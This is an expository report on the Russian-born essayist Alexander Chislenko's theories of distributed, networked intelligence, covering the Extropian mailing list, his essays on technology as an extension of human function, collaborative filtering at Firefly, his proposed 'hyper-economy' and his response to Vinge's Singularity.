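# Alexander Chislenko on hyperintelligence and the global brain

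## Who Chislenko was and what "hyperintelligence" means here

Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko (1959–2000) was a Russian-born programmer and essayist who wrote about how technology was changing the human mind. He saw tools, from clothes to search engines, as a continuation of biological evolution, and he expected intelligence beyond the human level to spread across a network of people and programs rather than emerge in a single machine. In this report, "hyperintelligence" means a superhuman intelligence that networked people and machines form together. The report uses the word for convenience, as it does not occur in any of his main texts that survive complete.

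Little is recorded about Chislenko's life. More and Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology about using technology to go beyond human limits, say he had a master's degree and describe him as an AI theorist and former researcher in the Society of Mind Group at MIT, but don't say when he was there. The group's name comes from Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind consists of many simple agents, none of them intelligent on its own. The only source for the date of Chislenko's emigration is Fandom, a fan-written wiki, which cites his home page for a move from Leningrad to Boston in 1989. In a 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?*, he called the move "a little personal singularity" and said the transition had been "extremely costly, lonely, and uncertain".

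His paid work was in collaborative filtering, which recommends things to a person from the ratings of people with similar tastes. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) writes that Chislenko led a team at Firefly, which Microsoft later bought, and that his recommendation systems were probably the most advanced in the world. Goertzel was his friend and colleague, so his praise of the systems should carry somewhat less weight. In 1999 Chislenko signed a post, *Re: question on transhumans*, from Intelligenesis Corp., Goertzel's AI company.

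### The Extropians and their mailing list

Chislenko published much of his writing among the Extropians, a mostly libertarian circle of technological optimists who wanted to pursue every technology that might take people beyond the limits of biology. Their name comes from "extropy", meant as the opposite of "entropy". According to Goertzel, the movement began in the late summer of 1988, when Max More, a philosopher, and T. O. Morrow put out fifty copies of a magazine called *Extropy*. An email list followed in 1991, a conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. The magazine had several thousand subscribers by 1997, when the website absorbed it. Goertzel calls the Extropians' creed "libertarian transhumanism". He shared much of their enthusiasm for technology, but thought its alliance with an uncompassionate libertarianism had to be opposed.

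Chislenko was close to the centre of this circle. On 30 April 1998, More (1998) announced in *New Main Editor for Extropy Online* that Chislenko, his "first choice", would take over the editing More had done for eight years. More stayed as editor-in-chief to oversee the general direction.

The list is a valuable source because Chislenko's posts there are dated replies to other people, often written in a hurry. On 4 November 1997 a subscriber named Doug Bailey, who had just finished *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec, suggested that every robot should send what it had learned about the world to a central database each night. Chislenko replied about an hour later in *Re: Moravec, "Intelligent" Robots, and a Central Robot Database* (1997). He called this his "favorite point", recalled having the same idea about three years earlier, and referred Bailey to an essay he had written at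 the time. His recollection dates the start of his theory to about 1994.

The list was also a narrow audience. When Goertzel proposed there that compassion might be an ethical universal, subscribers responded with a little flaming and some refutations in the style of Ayn Rand, then returned to their earlier discussion. He declined to pay the annual fee when his thirty free days ended. One person's experience over a month is weak evidence about a list that ran for years, but it is consistent with Chislenko's complaint, in his reply to Bailey, that his papers drew so little criticism that sharing his ideas hardly helped him to advance. His theory did not get the hostile criticism that might have improved it.

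### The global brain, the Singularity and two kinds of superhuman mind

The global brain is the idea that people and computers joined by a worldwide network come to work as one thinking system, with no person or computer in charge. Peter Russell named the idea in a book of the early 1980s. The Web later gave its supporters a concrete example, with pages acting as neurons and the links between them as synapses. To count as thinking, the network would have to weigh information and arrive at answers that nobody in it had worked out alone, which a telephone system does not do. Goertzel and the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen were among those who developed the idea from 1996 onwards.

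Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, uses the term "Singularity" for the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the future far harder to understand. In September 1998 he reduced the idea to two claims, in a message that the economist Robin Hanson (1998) quotes and answers in *Singularity: Vinge responds*. The first is that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result if technical progress continues for a few more years. The second is that once it exists, progress will be qualitatively less understandable than past advances. Neither claim specifies what form the superhuman intelligence would take, and Vinge's 1993 essay had allowed for several routes to it, including artificial intelligence, the amplification of human intelligence, biology, and growth out of the Internet. Hanson, who had wanted something definite enough to criticise, complained that Vinge seemed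 to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

People who believed in the Singularity could have quite different ideas about the kind of mind that would bring it about. One popular idea was a machine that improves itself. Goertzel describes the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, then one of the younger Extropians, called "seed AI". Programmers write a fairly simple, moderately intelligent program that can modify its own code. The program makes itself smarter, the smarter version makes better modifications, and this repeats until the program is more capable than its makers and can take over work on their remaining problems, including nanotechnology and longer life.

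The rival picture was a network in which people and machines share the work, and the superhuman ability belongs to the whole network. Readers at the time treated this as a separate subject from AI. In March 2000, Anders Sandberg maintained a directory of links on the Transhuman Page called *Intelligent and Distributed Systems*. It had separate headings for AI and distributed intelligence, and Sandberg put Chislenko under distributed intelligence.

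A seed AI differs from the network picture in who does the improving. A seed AI is one program revising one design, while the network has many parties with their own purposes, which improve separately and at different speeds without any of them needing to know the whole plan. The hardware need not differ. Goertzel mentions that discussions on Yudkowsky's own list led to a company whose software would let many computers on the Net act like a single vast machine, and a seed AI could presumably run on that too.

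Chislenko favoured the network, telling Bailey that an individual robot would be a "semi-intelligent and semi-autonomous front-end" to a global system of knowledge servers. The system would collect the experience of all the robots, generalise from it and test the results on a few machines. It would then either download the results where they were needed or do the robot's thinking for it remotely. Sixteen days later, in *Some thoughts on multi-agent systems and "hyper-economy"* (1997), he extended this idea from robots to intelligence in general, describing the future intelligence as "a collection of highly specialized tools" with fast connections between them. An apparent personality in such a system would be a set of limited contracts among components that perceive, plan and act, and the same components could serve many other personalities at once.

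Chislenko does not fit the global-brain picture neatly, though, because a brain belongs to somebody and he seems not to have decided whether his network would. At the end of his main essay, *Technology as Extension of Human Functional Architecture* (1997), he wrote that in the real post-human future identities "may completely dissolve", leaving a mixture of economy, anarchy and artificial intelligence that would look to present-day humans like "crazy functional soup". Yet in his hyper-economy post of the same year, he hoped that such systems would develop an "emerging self-awareness".

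People also have an uncertain place in Chislenko's forecast. In the main essay, they serve at an advanced stage as "semantic sensors" who judge what things mean and what they are worth, while machines organise the flow of knowledge. This mixed system of humans and machines matches the definition of hyperintelligence well, but the end of his forecast fits it less well. In an earlier essay on information filters, which More and Vita-More reprint, he expected the richness of the system to move gradually out of biological brains, until human involvement in evolution was of little interest "to anybody except humans themselves".

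### The word "hyperintelligence"

There is no sign that Chislenko used the word "hyperintelligence", although he liked the prefix. He wrote "hyper-economies" for economies in which software would show each participant what a thing is worth to them personally, in addition to its general price, and he offered "super-economies" in the same sentence as an alternative. Neither "hyperintelligence" nor "global brain" appears in the 1997 essay, the essay on information filters, the two list posts of November 1997 or his 1998 comment on the Singularity. Both terms are also absent from the long portrait of him by Goertzel, who was himself a global-brain theorist.

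Chislenko used the phrase "distributed Artificial Intelligence" in both the essay and the hyper-economy post. Researchers had for years used it as the name of a field that studied groups of cooperating programs, and he extended it to cover the far future of civilisation. To Bailey he spoke of "the global system". He also used the phrase "global technosocium", apparently meaning society and its technology as one worldwide whole.

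These phrases describe an arrangement. "A hyperintelligence" sounds like a being, with a point of view and perhaps intentions, and to read the word back into Chislenko would quietly answer the question that he left open about whether anyone would be there. That is the main reason to keep his vocabulary apart from the label. (A smaller reason is that the philosopher Susan Schneider now uses "hyperintelligent" in a sense of her own, for a kind of AI system that she contrasts with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of a human mind. Her usage has no bearing on what Chislenko meant.)

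The word's absence from five texts doesn't prove that he never used it. He wrote many more, and one of the missing texts is where a reader would look first.

### What survives of his writing

The missing text is *Networking in the Mind Age*. Sandberg's directory lists it, along with a German version in the online magazine *Telepolis*, and describes it in one line as a discussion of the possibilities of distributed intelligence. Nearby entries include a page on how the Web might develop into a "Super-Brain" and two essays on global brains by Gottfried Mayer-Kress, so by 2000 a newcomer was likely to find Chislenko listed alongside writing on the global brain, whatever terms he used himself. *Networking in the Mind Age* is almost certainly the essay he recommended to Bailey. He gave no title in that post, but he said he had written the essay in response to Moravec's "next book on Mind Age",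 and the phrase "Mind Age" also appears in the title. No full text is readily available in either language. Only his own summary of its starting point and whatever passages other people quoted remain.

The later work is much more complete. The main essay, the essay on information filters and the comment on the Singularity all survive in full. The main essay evidently began as a talk, since Chislenko gives "my notes for this speech" as an example of a tool that extends the mind from outside the body. He wrote the comment on the Singularity for an online debate. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, lists both Chislenko and Heylighen among the 34 people he invited to take part.

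More and Vita-More's biographical note places the main essay at a 1999 conference and dates the filters essay to 1997. But the main essay has a 1997 copyright line, and the reprint in their own book says *Extropy* first published the filters essay in 1996. The earlier dates are surely right. The error matters a little because a reader who trusted the note would place the main essay two years after the hyper-economy post and take it as his last word, when both date from 1997.

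At least two separate archives hold Chislenko's list posts as he originally wrote them. He told readers of the hyper-economy post that the latest version of the article was on his website, so the archived post may well be an early version of a text he kept revising. There is little record of his conversation beyond Goertzel's memory. Yudkowsky, who had the opposite picture of how superhuman intelligence would arrive, says in a tribute posted to the list in May 2000 that he never met Chislenko and knew him through his writings.

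Chislenko may never have put some of the theory in writing. In the reply to Bailey, he mentions "more interesting considerations" that he had not written down. In the hyper-economy post, he reports some progress on both the theory and the software but says it is too early to write about the details.

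## 1994–1997: technology as the next stage of evolution

### The reply to Moravec

Chislenko developed his theory in answer to Hans Moravec's *The Age of Mind*, a book that was never published under that title. In his earlier book, *Mind Children*, Moravec had extrapolated the growth of computing power and concluded that machines would match human intelligence by about 2040. Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, previewed *The Age of Mind* and expected Bantam to publish it early in 1994, but Bantam cancelled it. Easton (1997), in *FYI:psychoceramics*, recalls receiving the manuscript for review "a couple of years ago" and shelving the review when the project collapsed. Chislenko must therefore have read a manuscript or an excerpt in about 1994. He may also have met the ideas among the Extropians, since *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1994) appeared in the proceedings of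 their first conference that April.

His response, presumably *Networking in the Mind Age*, therefore dates from about 1994 or 1995. The German version must be later, because *Telepolis* only started in 1996. Chislenko told Bailey in November 1997 only that this essay started from a network of robots that share what they learn, and then went off in several directions. His 1997 essay is the best guide to those directions, though he may have changed his mind by then.

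Suppose a hospital robot in this network comes to a door whose lever opens upwards. Its stored routine pushes the lever down and fails to open the door, so the robot sends its camera images and force readings to a "knowledge server". The server can learn little from one failure, but it may also hold records from thirty other robots that got stuck at similar doors, and from one whose arm slipped and lifted the lever by accident. By comparing these records, the server derives the rule that a robot should lift a lever that resists a moderate push down. It then tests the rule on five robots in different buildings. Four get through and the fifth bends an old lever, so the server adds a limit on force and downloads the revised rule to any robot that works among such doors. A cheap robot with no room to store the rule can send a picture of the door and get the movements back one at a time, which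 is what Chislenko meant by "remote thinking". Each robot keeps only a few adjustments of its own, such as to the strength of its grip.

In this way, thousands of robots can learn from one lucky accident. Bailey's nightly upload to a central database would also have pooled the robots' records, but Chislenko added the steps that turn records into tested skills. Those steps happen on the servers, so most of the intelligence is there too. He didn't discuss the drawbacks. A robot that relies on the servers will be stuck at the door if its connection fails, and a bad rule that happens to work on five robots will go out to all of them.

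Moravec did expect robots to share what they learned, although Bailey thought the idea had not occurred to him. In a magazine profile reproduced by Elon University, Moravec expects that by 2030 a robot will pass on each new fact or skill as easily as people send a program over the Net. Chislenko disagreed with him about where this would lead. Moravec had already observed, in *The Universal Robot*, that more and more essential human activity takes place outside human bodies and minds, in written records and lately in machines. He expected the machines to develop "a volition and purposes of their own", and in the profile's headline they displace humans as the dominant form of life. Chislenko agreed that this activity was moving outside humans, but doubted that it would become contained in separate minds again, this time those of robots.

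The philosopher Nick Bostrom answered Chislenko's complaint about the lack of criticism the next day. He said that many people on the list were interested and suggested that Chislenko post a few paragraphs on something controversial.

### Why useful functions leave the body

The 1997 essay gives the general argument for why intelligence should spread out like this. Chislenko argues that competition pushes systems to become more complex, because a system of a given complexity can perform only so many functions. Systems also have to be integrated, or their parts will not act together. Complexity and integration help a system do well at what it already does, but to become something else it needs a third property, which he calls liquidity.

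Liquidity has two parts. The first is a structure's independence from the material that carries it. A pressure wave crosses water without taking the water along, a living thing passes its features on to a separate body, and a text can move from paper to disk and keep its meaning. Chislenko concludes that moving "bits without moving atoms" is billions of years old. The second part is internal. Because copying alone only produces more of the same thing, a structure must also be able to modify itself and combine with others, which requires modules and common interfaces.

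Integration and liquidity conflict, because a tightly connected body is hard to rebuild. Chislenko treats the organism as evolution's compromise between the two. Each body is tightly integrated but temporary, and the larger living system, an ecology or a society, is made of loose, changing arrangements of these bodies.

But one body cannot hold every useful function. It would have to carry all its implements everywhere, even those it was not using. It would also evolve poorly, because each function would contribute less to survival, so a mutation that improved one would hardly affect the animal's chances. Chislenko argues that people avoided these problems by becoming a generic core that takes on attachments, some briefly and some, like a trade, for life. The attachments "get tested and evolve independently". A spade can go through a hundred versions while the hand stays the same, and a bad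 spade usually wastes its owner's time without affecting how many children they have.

Chislenko thinks storage was the first function to leave the body, beginning with spare food, then fuel, money and written memory. Small pieces of decision-making followed. Even a mousetrap acts on logic that its owner has delegated to it, and a software agent differs mainly in being more liquid, since it can copy itself and work far away.

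Most of these additions stay outside the skin because the human body has no clean internal interfaces to plug technology into. Chislenko suggested the word "fyborg", short for "functional cyborg", for a person extended from outside. A cyborg in the usual sense has machinery built in, while a fyborg might just wear glasses. Cooking counts too, and he calls it a wrapper around digestion because people rarely eat anything that hasn't been cooked, cut, peeled or washed. Even a naked person would be full of artificial concepts. The term covers everybody who has ever lived in a human society, so it can't distinguish one kind of person from another, but it does make it hard to say that merging with technology is a step people have yet to take.

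### From moving goods to moving meaning

Detached functions have to reach the people who need them, so Chislenko devotes much of the essay to transport. He distinguishes physical, signal and semantic transport, each of which comes into demand when the previous one starts to work well. Once ships and lorries can take goods almost anywhere, the difficulty is knowing what to send where. Telephones and computer networks carry that information, but eventually there is so much of it that nobody can tell which signals matter to whom.

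By then the barriers are semantic. A chemist may have the answer to a textile engineer's problem, but the two don't know each other and describe the problem in different words. Chislenko compares this to the "reproductive isolation" of populations that no longer interbreed. Semantic transport would store information and send it to people according to its content. He sees search engines and collaborative filtering as early examples.

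Chislenko's forecast reverses the old relation between people and tools, in which tools were small and specialised and people decided how everything fitted together. Machines would organise the whole, while people would specialise in making particular things and judging their quality, as "semantic sensors". The robots in his post have much the same job, but they detect walls and levers rather than meaning and value.

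His argument from transport has a mixed record. He expected that within a decade or two homes would have all the bandwidth a person can take in, with high-quality video, and for much of the rich world that was about right. He also expected cheap communication to end national sovereignty and make territorial wars obsolete in advanced economies. Russia's war for territory in Ukraine, another industrial state, is hard to reconcile with that. Ideas may cross borders freely, but states still use soldiers and tax collectors to control territory.

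People get the role of semantic sensors because machines in 1997 were poor at judging what a text was about or whether it was any good. Language models now do much of this work. Human judgments of value may still be special, since they are often about what is valuable to humans, but judging meaning no longer looks like a secure job for people.

### What becomes of a person

Chislenko thought that identity had once been simple because what was attached to a person's bones was more or less what the person owned, felt and controlled. Technology separates these, so someone can control a machine that belongs to somebody else, and might one day think partly with rented memory. He asked, without answering, who should be punished if a criminal makes many copies of himself and then alters himself beyond recognition.

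To describe the beings of the distant future, Chislenko borrowed Charles Platt's word "infomorphs", meaning intelligent beings that exist as information and do not depend on any particular body. He thought even an infomorph had some identity as a functioning unit, so he preferred the term "teleological thread", a sequence of goals that an outside observer could, "with some stretch of imagination", still call one being. In his 1998 comment on the Singularity, he described the thread as a chain of systems, each creating the next for some purpose out of temporary parts.

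Such a being would occasionally undergo what he called "death forward", an improvement so thorough that the earlier self no longer exists in any reasonable sense. In 1998 he called this a subjective problem with a subjective solution, which was to drop the idea of a static identity and "think of yourself as a process". In *Current Futurist Thought*, a page of links that includes thanks to Chislenko, Mishka extends the idea by saying that a singularity would not be a singularity for an identity that was itself changing fast enough.

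This is consoling up to a point. Most people survive large changes of belief and character between the ages of ten and fifty, and don't mourn the ten-year-old as dead. But Chislenko admits that the goals change too, so nothing need stay constant throughout the process. Each stage merely produces the next, as parents produce children, and people don't usually think of having children as a way of surviving. Calling oneself a process changes what one counts as a loss, but doesn't settle whether the eventual being is oneself or a successor.

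Chislenko writes mostly of "progress-oriented individuals" who change because they want to, but his premises suggest that the choice would not be entirely free. If competition drives all systems towards liquidity, people who would rather stay as they are will also come under pressure to change. Moravec was blunter in a passage that Hanson quoted on the Extropians' list in May 2000. He wrote that in the long run "survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing", because competitors keep getting better.

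### Does selection among tools work like natural selection?

Technology does resemble biological evolution in some ways. Tools vary, people copy the ones that work, and later versions keep most of the earlier design. Separate modules are also an advantage in both living bodies and technology, and this is the best part of Chislenko's argument.

The mechanism is different, though. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) describes Darwinian evolution as driven by blind chance and progressing "by burying its many mistakes", and he calls learning a faster kind of evolution. An engineer whose bridge sways finds out why and builds the correction into the next bridge, instead of trying many random designs. Biologists call the inheritance of such acquired improvements Lamarckism, and genes do not normally work this way. Designs also combine across lines of descent, as when cameras were added to telephones.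 This contrast with biology is weaker, because genes can also pass between individuals of the same generation, which *Cooperative Evolution* defines as horizontal gene transfer.

A larger difference is that a spade's design spreads if people want spades, whereas an animal's design spreads if the animal reproduces. The closest natural parallel is the breeding of dogs or wheat, in which people choose which variants to continue, according to their own purposes. Chislenko defines technology as "anything intentionally designed", so he can hardly treat intention as a minor detail.

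He also sees too much direction in biological evolution. Competition does not always favour complexity. Tapeworms, for example, descend from animals with guts but have lost their own. And when he says that nature makes bodies temporary to keep the larger system liquid, he gives ageing a purpose that most biologists would reject. They usually explain ageing by saying that natural selection acts only weakly on what happens late in life, so harmful effects accumulate there.

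A looser notion of evolution might suit Chislenko better. *Stability-based sorting* (Toman and Flegr, 2017) examines a process behind "(not only) biological evolution", in which things that persist accumulate whether or not they reproduce. This would include the waves and crystals at the start of Chislenko's history. But the principle applies to almost anything, and it gives no reason to expect growing liquidity or minds spread over networks. His continuity claim holds only in a narrower form than he suggested. Animals and toolmakers both face the problem of fitting many functions into one body, and toolmakers solve it by other means.

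### Do successive stages of evolution fight to the death?

Fandom attributes to Chislenko the remark that representatives of consecutive evolutionary stages are "rarely in mortal conflict". In its examples, multi-celled organisms did not drive out single-celled ones, animals have not exterminated all plants, and cars have not eliminated all pedestrians. According to the remark, successive stages cooperate where their interests meet and otherwise ignore each other, while the real pressure on each comes from its own kind. Fandom gives no source, and the remark is not in the 1997 essay, the reply to Bailey or the 1998 comment. It reads like an answer to Moravec's forecast of displacement, so it plausibly comes from *Networking in the Mind Age*, but that is a guess.

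Biology offers it some support. Mitochondria, which supply modern cells with energy, were once free-living cells. The green parts of plant cells descend from cyanobacteria, as Dorion Sagan notes, so an older form of life survives inside a newer one. Flegr (2009) adds a general reason for coexistence, that an organism with some highly developed organs will have others that are poorly developed, which makes one species less likely to force out all its competitors.

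The first problem is the word "stages". *Anagenetic changes in individual traits progress in different directions*, another chapter of Flegr's textbook, points out that every species alive today has an equally long line of ancestors. A modern bacterium has therefore been evolving for as long as people have, and is not a leftover from an earlier stage. The examples also include only survivors. They leave out the forms that vanished when something better arrived, even though most species that ever lived are extinct.

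Humans are the most awkward case. Falkowski and Tchernov write that the human species has "displaced, extinguished, or impacted virtually every extant vertebrate species", and that people use about 42 per cent of what land plants produce. Little of this was mortal conflict in the sense of fighting, because people wanted the land the animals lived on. The cyanobacteria raised oxygen from under 1 to 20 per cent of the atmosphere and probably poisoned many microbes that could not tolerate it, without competing with them in any ordinary way.

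The car example is also weaker than it seems. Pedestrians still exist, but cars kill more than 200,000 of them a year. The horse is a closer comparison because it did the same work as the car, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Pedestrians remained because cars exist to carry people. So coexistence seems to depend on whether the newcomer needs the older form, or at least doesn't need the same resources. In Chislenko's essay, the first condition protects people for as long as the system needs semantic sensors.

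### Delivery drones and robots that share what they learn

Chislenko predicted in the essay that in "maybe 5 to 10 years", or between 2002 and 2007, small flying robots would deliver light objects and let people look around distant places. He reasoned that ground robots still needed much better image recognition, while in the air there was "not much to bump into", and that satellite positioning and cellular modems had solved the remaining problems.

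He was about ten years too early. The company Zipline started flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016, and by 2025 Wing, a sister company of Google, was delivering shopping from Walmart stores around Dallas. Even then, drone delivery was local and far from a normal way to receive a parcel. Drones had to fly not only through empty sky but also near the ground, among trees, wires and people, and companies had to satisfy aviation authorities about all of it.

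His warnings have proved more accurate than his predicted dates. He thought people would use small drones to smuggle drugs, spy and kill because they were cheap and anonymous, and that society had little protection against them. In June 2025 Ukraine hid small drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and used them to destroy bombers on their airfields.

Chislenko gave no date for his robot forecast (the year 2030 is Moravec's), and much of it has already come true. In 2016 Google researchers had four robot arms pool their experience of opening doors, and the shared training gave better results on varied doors than one robot working alone. In September 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could perform tasks on one type of robot that it had learned only on another. This is close to Chislenko's step of generalising from pooled records, but people still choose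 the data and run the training, whereas he imagined a network doing this more or less continuously.

"Remote thinking" is less settled. Protocolized's *A Primordial Computing Soup* describes rovers whose "brain" is spread across the vehicles and the language models that can control them, with protocols for finding a capable model, checking its work and paying for it. Chislenko would have recognised this idea. But in June 2025 Google DeepMind released a version of its robot model that runs on the robot itself, for places where the connection is slow or missing. Such a robot can learn from the experience of many others and still work without a network connection.

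## 1997–2000: a market of people and programs instead of a single superhuman AI

### Collaborative filtering and Firefly

In his paid work, Chislenko built a modest early version of semantic transport. By September 1996 he was writing to the Extropians' list about software agents for collaborative filtering. Crosby (1996), in *Automated Collaborative Filtering*, replied that a recent Computerworld article had mentioned Firefly and only about three other companies working on such agents. By March 1997 Chislenko was posting from a Firefly address. The company had grown out of Ringo, a music recommender that Upendra Shardanand and Pattie Maes built at MIT. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, had applied collaborative filtering to netnews, a huge stream of online discussion, to help readers find articles they would like.

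Heylighen (2001), in *Collaborative Filtering*, explains the usual method. The system records many people's preferences and measures how similar each person's are to those of the person who wants advice. It then averages the ratings of the most similar people, often giving the closest matches more weight. If s is another person's similarity and r is that person's rating, the formula is:

predicted rating = (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

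In this illustration, which is not Chislenko's own algorithm, Anna wants to know whether she would like a film. Ben, whose past ratings give him a similarity to her of 0.9, gave the film 5 out of 5. Carla, at 0.6, gave it 4, and David, at 0.1, gave it 1. Multiplying each rating by similarity and adding the results gives 4.5 + 2.4 + 0.1 = 7.0, and dividing by the total similarity of 1.6 predicts a rating of about 4.4. A plain average would be 3.3. David's low rating has little effect on the prediction because his past ratings have little in common with Anna's.

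The method may need thousands of people to rate dozens of things each before its recommendations are any good, so the first users do the most work for the least benefit. When Goertzel tried to buy a *Bananas in Pyjamas* film on Amazon for his young daughter, the site also recommended *Texas Chainsaw Massacre II*. He guessed that the only previous buyer of the first film had also bought the second. Amazon did at least spare its early users the work of rating things, because it treated purchases as ratings.

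### How recommendations improve thinking

Chislenko thought such systems made people more intelligent, and Goertzel calls the technology "a kind of collective smart drug". In *TECH*, a post to the list, Chislenko (1997) argued that the ability to choose effectively among options distinguishes intelligence from the lack of it. On this view, a chemist who finds a better paper because strangers with similar interests rated it has become slightly more intelligent, and her ratings help them in the same way.

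In the post, Chislenko answered the objection he heard most often, that filtering would end lucky discoveries. He said that luck is the best way to find good things only when there is no better way, and that people can still go for a walk now that there are trains. He also pointed out that a filter need not be based on similar tastes. A teacher could ask for whatever students found hardest, a researcher could ask for problems that had puzzled colleagues, and anybody could ask for something random.

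This last answer is good if the reader controls the filter. But on most large platforms, the company controls it and has its own reasons for what it shows people. Chislenko (1997) saw this danger in *Semantic Web vision paper*, where he warned that companies would try to control personal data and the standards for encoding it. He wanted open standards for describing documents, people and their interests, so that services would compete on how well they processed knowledge instead of hoarding it. Networked servers could then generalise from the shared data and solve problems together, at first with people's direct help and later increasingly alone. This was his scheme for robots that share what they learn, applied to the whole Web.

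### What a price leaves out

The Hypereconomy extends the idea from films and articles to everything that people or programs might want. In his November 1997 post, Chislenko credits ordinary prices with getting selfish and short-sighted agents to adjust to each other's needs without a central plan. For example, if frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises and people drink less coffee, though few of them know about the frost.

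A price is the same number for everybody, so a student can't tell from a statistics textbook's sixty-dollar price whether she will understand it. Chislenko proposed "a second signalling mechanism" that would work alongside prices and estimate what a thing is worth to a particular agent in a particular situation. It would use a matrix instead of a single number, with entries of the form "value of this object for a purpose P as estimated by an agent A". One teacher might value the textbook at ninety dollars for a nurse studying for an exam and at ten for an engineer who needs a reference book, while another teacher might disagree about both. The nurse's software would presumably give most weight to advisers whose estimates had served similar people well, much as a film recommender does.

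In September 1998 he presented the idea at an engineering conference with Madan Ramakrishnan. *Hyper-economy* (Chislenko and Ramakrishnan, 1998) places it in a long history of signals that turned isolated organisms into "adaptive distributed cognition systems". The paper lists Chislenko's affiliation as the Society of Mind Group, which dates his time there to about 1998. It also introduces counterparts to financial derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Goertzel's example is a shopping agent that buys lettuce, options on lettuce, and perhaps options on advice from other agents.

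Chislenko expected the agents to be highly specialised. It is easier for a human translator to translate an article than to teach somebody else to translate, but a computer can pass on the skill by copying a program. Distance also hardly matters inside a network, so a specialised agent can work wherever it is useful.

Because programs are easy to copy, a company with one capable general program can also put a copy into every job, and it then needs no market among different kinds of agent. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which one Claude model divides a question among several others. The system did 90 per cent better than a single model on the company's own test. Division of labour helped, but the lead model assigned the work without any buying or selling.

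### Matchmakers and payment

Someone also has to notice when one agent has what another needs. Chislenko gave this work to "meta-agents", which would coordinate the others and decide who owns a piece of knowledge, without coercion. In *ECON*, Chislenko (1997) had argued that the decision that a transaction should happen is valuable in itself. But it is difficult to pay for on a market. The economist Kenneth Arrow had explained part of the difficulty in 1962. Buyers can't judge a piece of information until they know it, and then they no longer need to buy it. Chislenko thought this difficulty was why intelligent systems usually attach the part that decides directly to the part that acts, as with a brain and its body or managers and their employees. The Hypereconomy would have to reward meta-agents for matching other agents without giving them control over those agents.

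Contributors would earn money according to how much others valued what they had made. Goertzel says Chislenko modeled this on a website that paid people more for product reviews that other users rated highly, and wanted scientists to earn money from papers in the same way. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) had already proposed a similar market, with software systems in which programs trade with one another and their authors receive royalties.

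Mark Crosby replied to the November post that he would gladly pay a few cents or a dollar for a useful recommendation. He thought payments could themselves serve as ratings. He preferred signals from people's behaviour to explicit scores, though he saw that collecting those signals would threaten privacy. Payment also gives people a reason to cheat. Scientists could praise their friends' papers, and sellers could hire reviewers, as some online sellers now do.

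Chislenko's posts contain no defence against this. They also don't explain whose estimate counts when agents disagree, how a meta-agent can settle an ownership dispute if the loser rejects the result, or who can dismiss a bad meta-agent. Mitchell Porter, another subscriber, suggested that Chislenko first needed a general theory of functional systems, with a list of elementary functions and rules for combining them. In January 1997, Chislenko was unsure whether a general economics with more than one measure of value would ever exist. The conference paper goes further by including methods for combining prices with estimates of usefulness, and a study of how efficient these methods are in different economic settings. But a working market of this kind would also have needed rules for disputes and fraud.

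### No single moment of change

Chislenko presented the Hypereconomy to a wider audience in the 1998 debate about the Singularity. Thirteen of the people Hanson had invited commented on Vinge's concept. Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September.

Chislenko wrote that he "no longer" expected a single point after which progress would speed up without limit or break unpredictably. He thought unpredictability depended on who was trying to predict. In his view, nobody had a good model of modern civilisation, and for most people the future was already as confusing as it would ever be. Research organisations, however, might understand the whole system better than anybody had before. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer, can be approached from many places and moves as the observer does.

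He also distrusted the graphs because futurists tended to pick whatever was growing fastest, which was often about to slow down. They had watched population, then energy use, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Chislenko expected people to lose interest in computing power too and turn to less numerical measures, such as the stability of the "global technosocium".

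That hasn't happened. Twenty-eight years later, computing power is still among the main things AI forecasters measure. One of his examples of stalled progress was also wrong. He thought the accuracy of weather forecasts had "ground to a halt", but Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported in *Nature* in 2015 that forecasts had been gaining about one useful day per decade. Much of the gain came from more powerful computers.

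Vinge agreed that people give most attention to whatever is about to peak. But he thought computing hardware deserved special treatment because, unlike population or energy use, it plausibly leads to superhuman intelligence. This seems right, since better problem-solving can help with all the other limits. On the list, he also accepted that people who became more than human might see the change as a "horizon", but the word suggested to him that they would still be the same people afterwards. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, which is too large a change to describe as an embryo reaching its horizon.

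Another subscriber, Damien Sullivan, took up Chislenko's ideas about liquid intelligence and argued that much of the expected change had already happened. Companies form, dissolve and recombine, and together they make airliners that no single person fully understands. Sullivan thought that direct links between minds would transform individuals, but that larger organisations would work much as they do now, only more efficiently. If so, the Hypereconomy would be an improved version of the existing market, not a new kind of mind. Chislenko hoped for more, since he wanted the system to store and reason about its own signals.

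### The "super-Borg" and the Soviet collapse

Chislenko's ideal was "a free-market Society of Mind", with many different goals, voluntary coordination, and "sophisticated balancing mechanisms and safeguards". He feared the alternative, a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg". (In *Star Trek*, the Borg absorb other species into a single collective mind.) A network can therefore be a danger as well as a remedy. He worried about one set of goals dominating everything and about a system too uniform to survive its own mistakes.

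He called for research on multi-agent systems, game and contract theory, the structure of minds, new forms of social organisation, secure communication, and what a person is once identity is no longer fixed. He also wanted people to popularise this work and show that such a future was feasible, an unusually practical conclusion for the debate. He considered it a "historical duty" to build the tools for the future one wants, whereas a strict belief in unpredictability would make such efforts pointless.

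Chislenko's own history gave him another reason to worry. In February 1998, he described the fall of the Soviet Union as a "mini-singularity" in which party officials, generals, industrial bosses and the mafia took the gains. They were better placed to use the turmoil than the dissidents who had caused it, and ordinary people lost their savings. He wrote that he now had less motivation to work for a "common Singularity".

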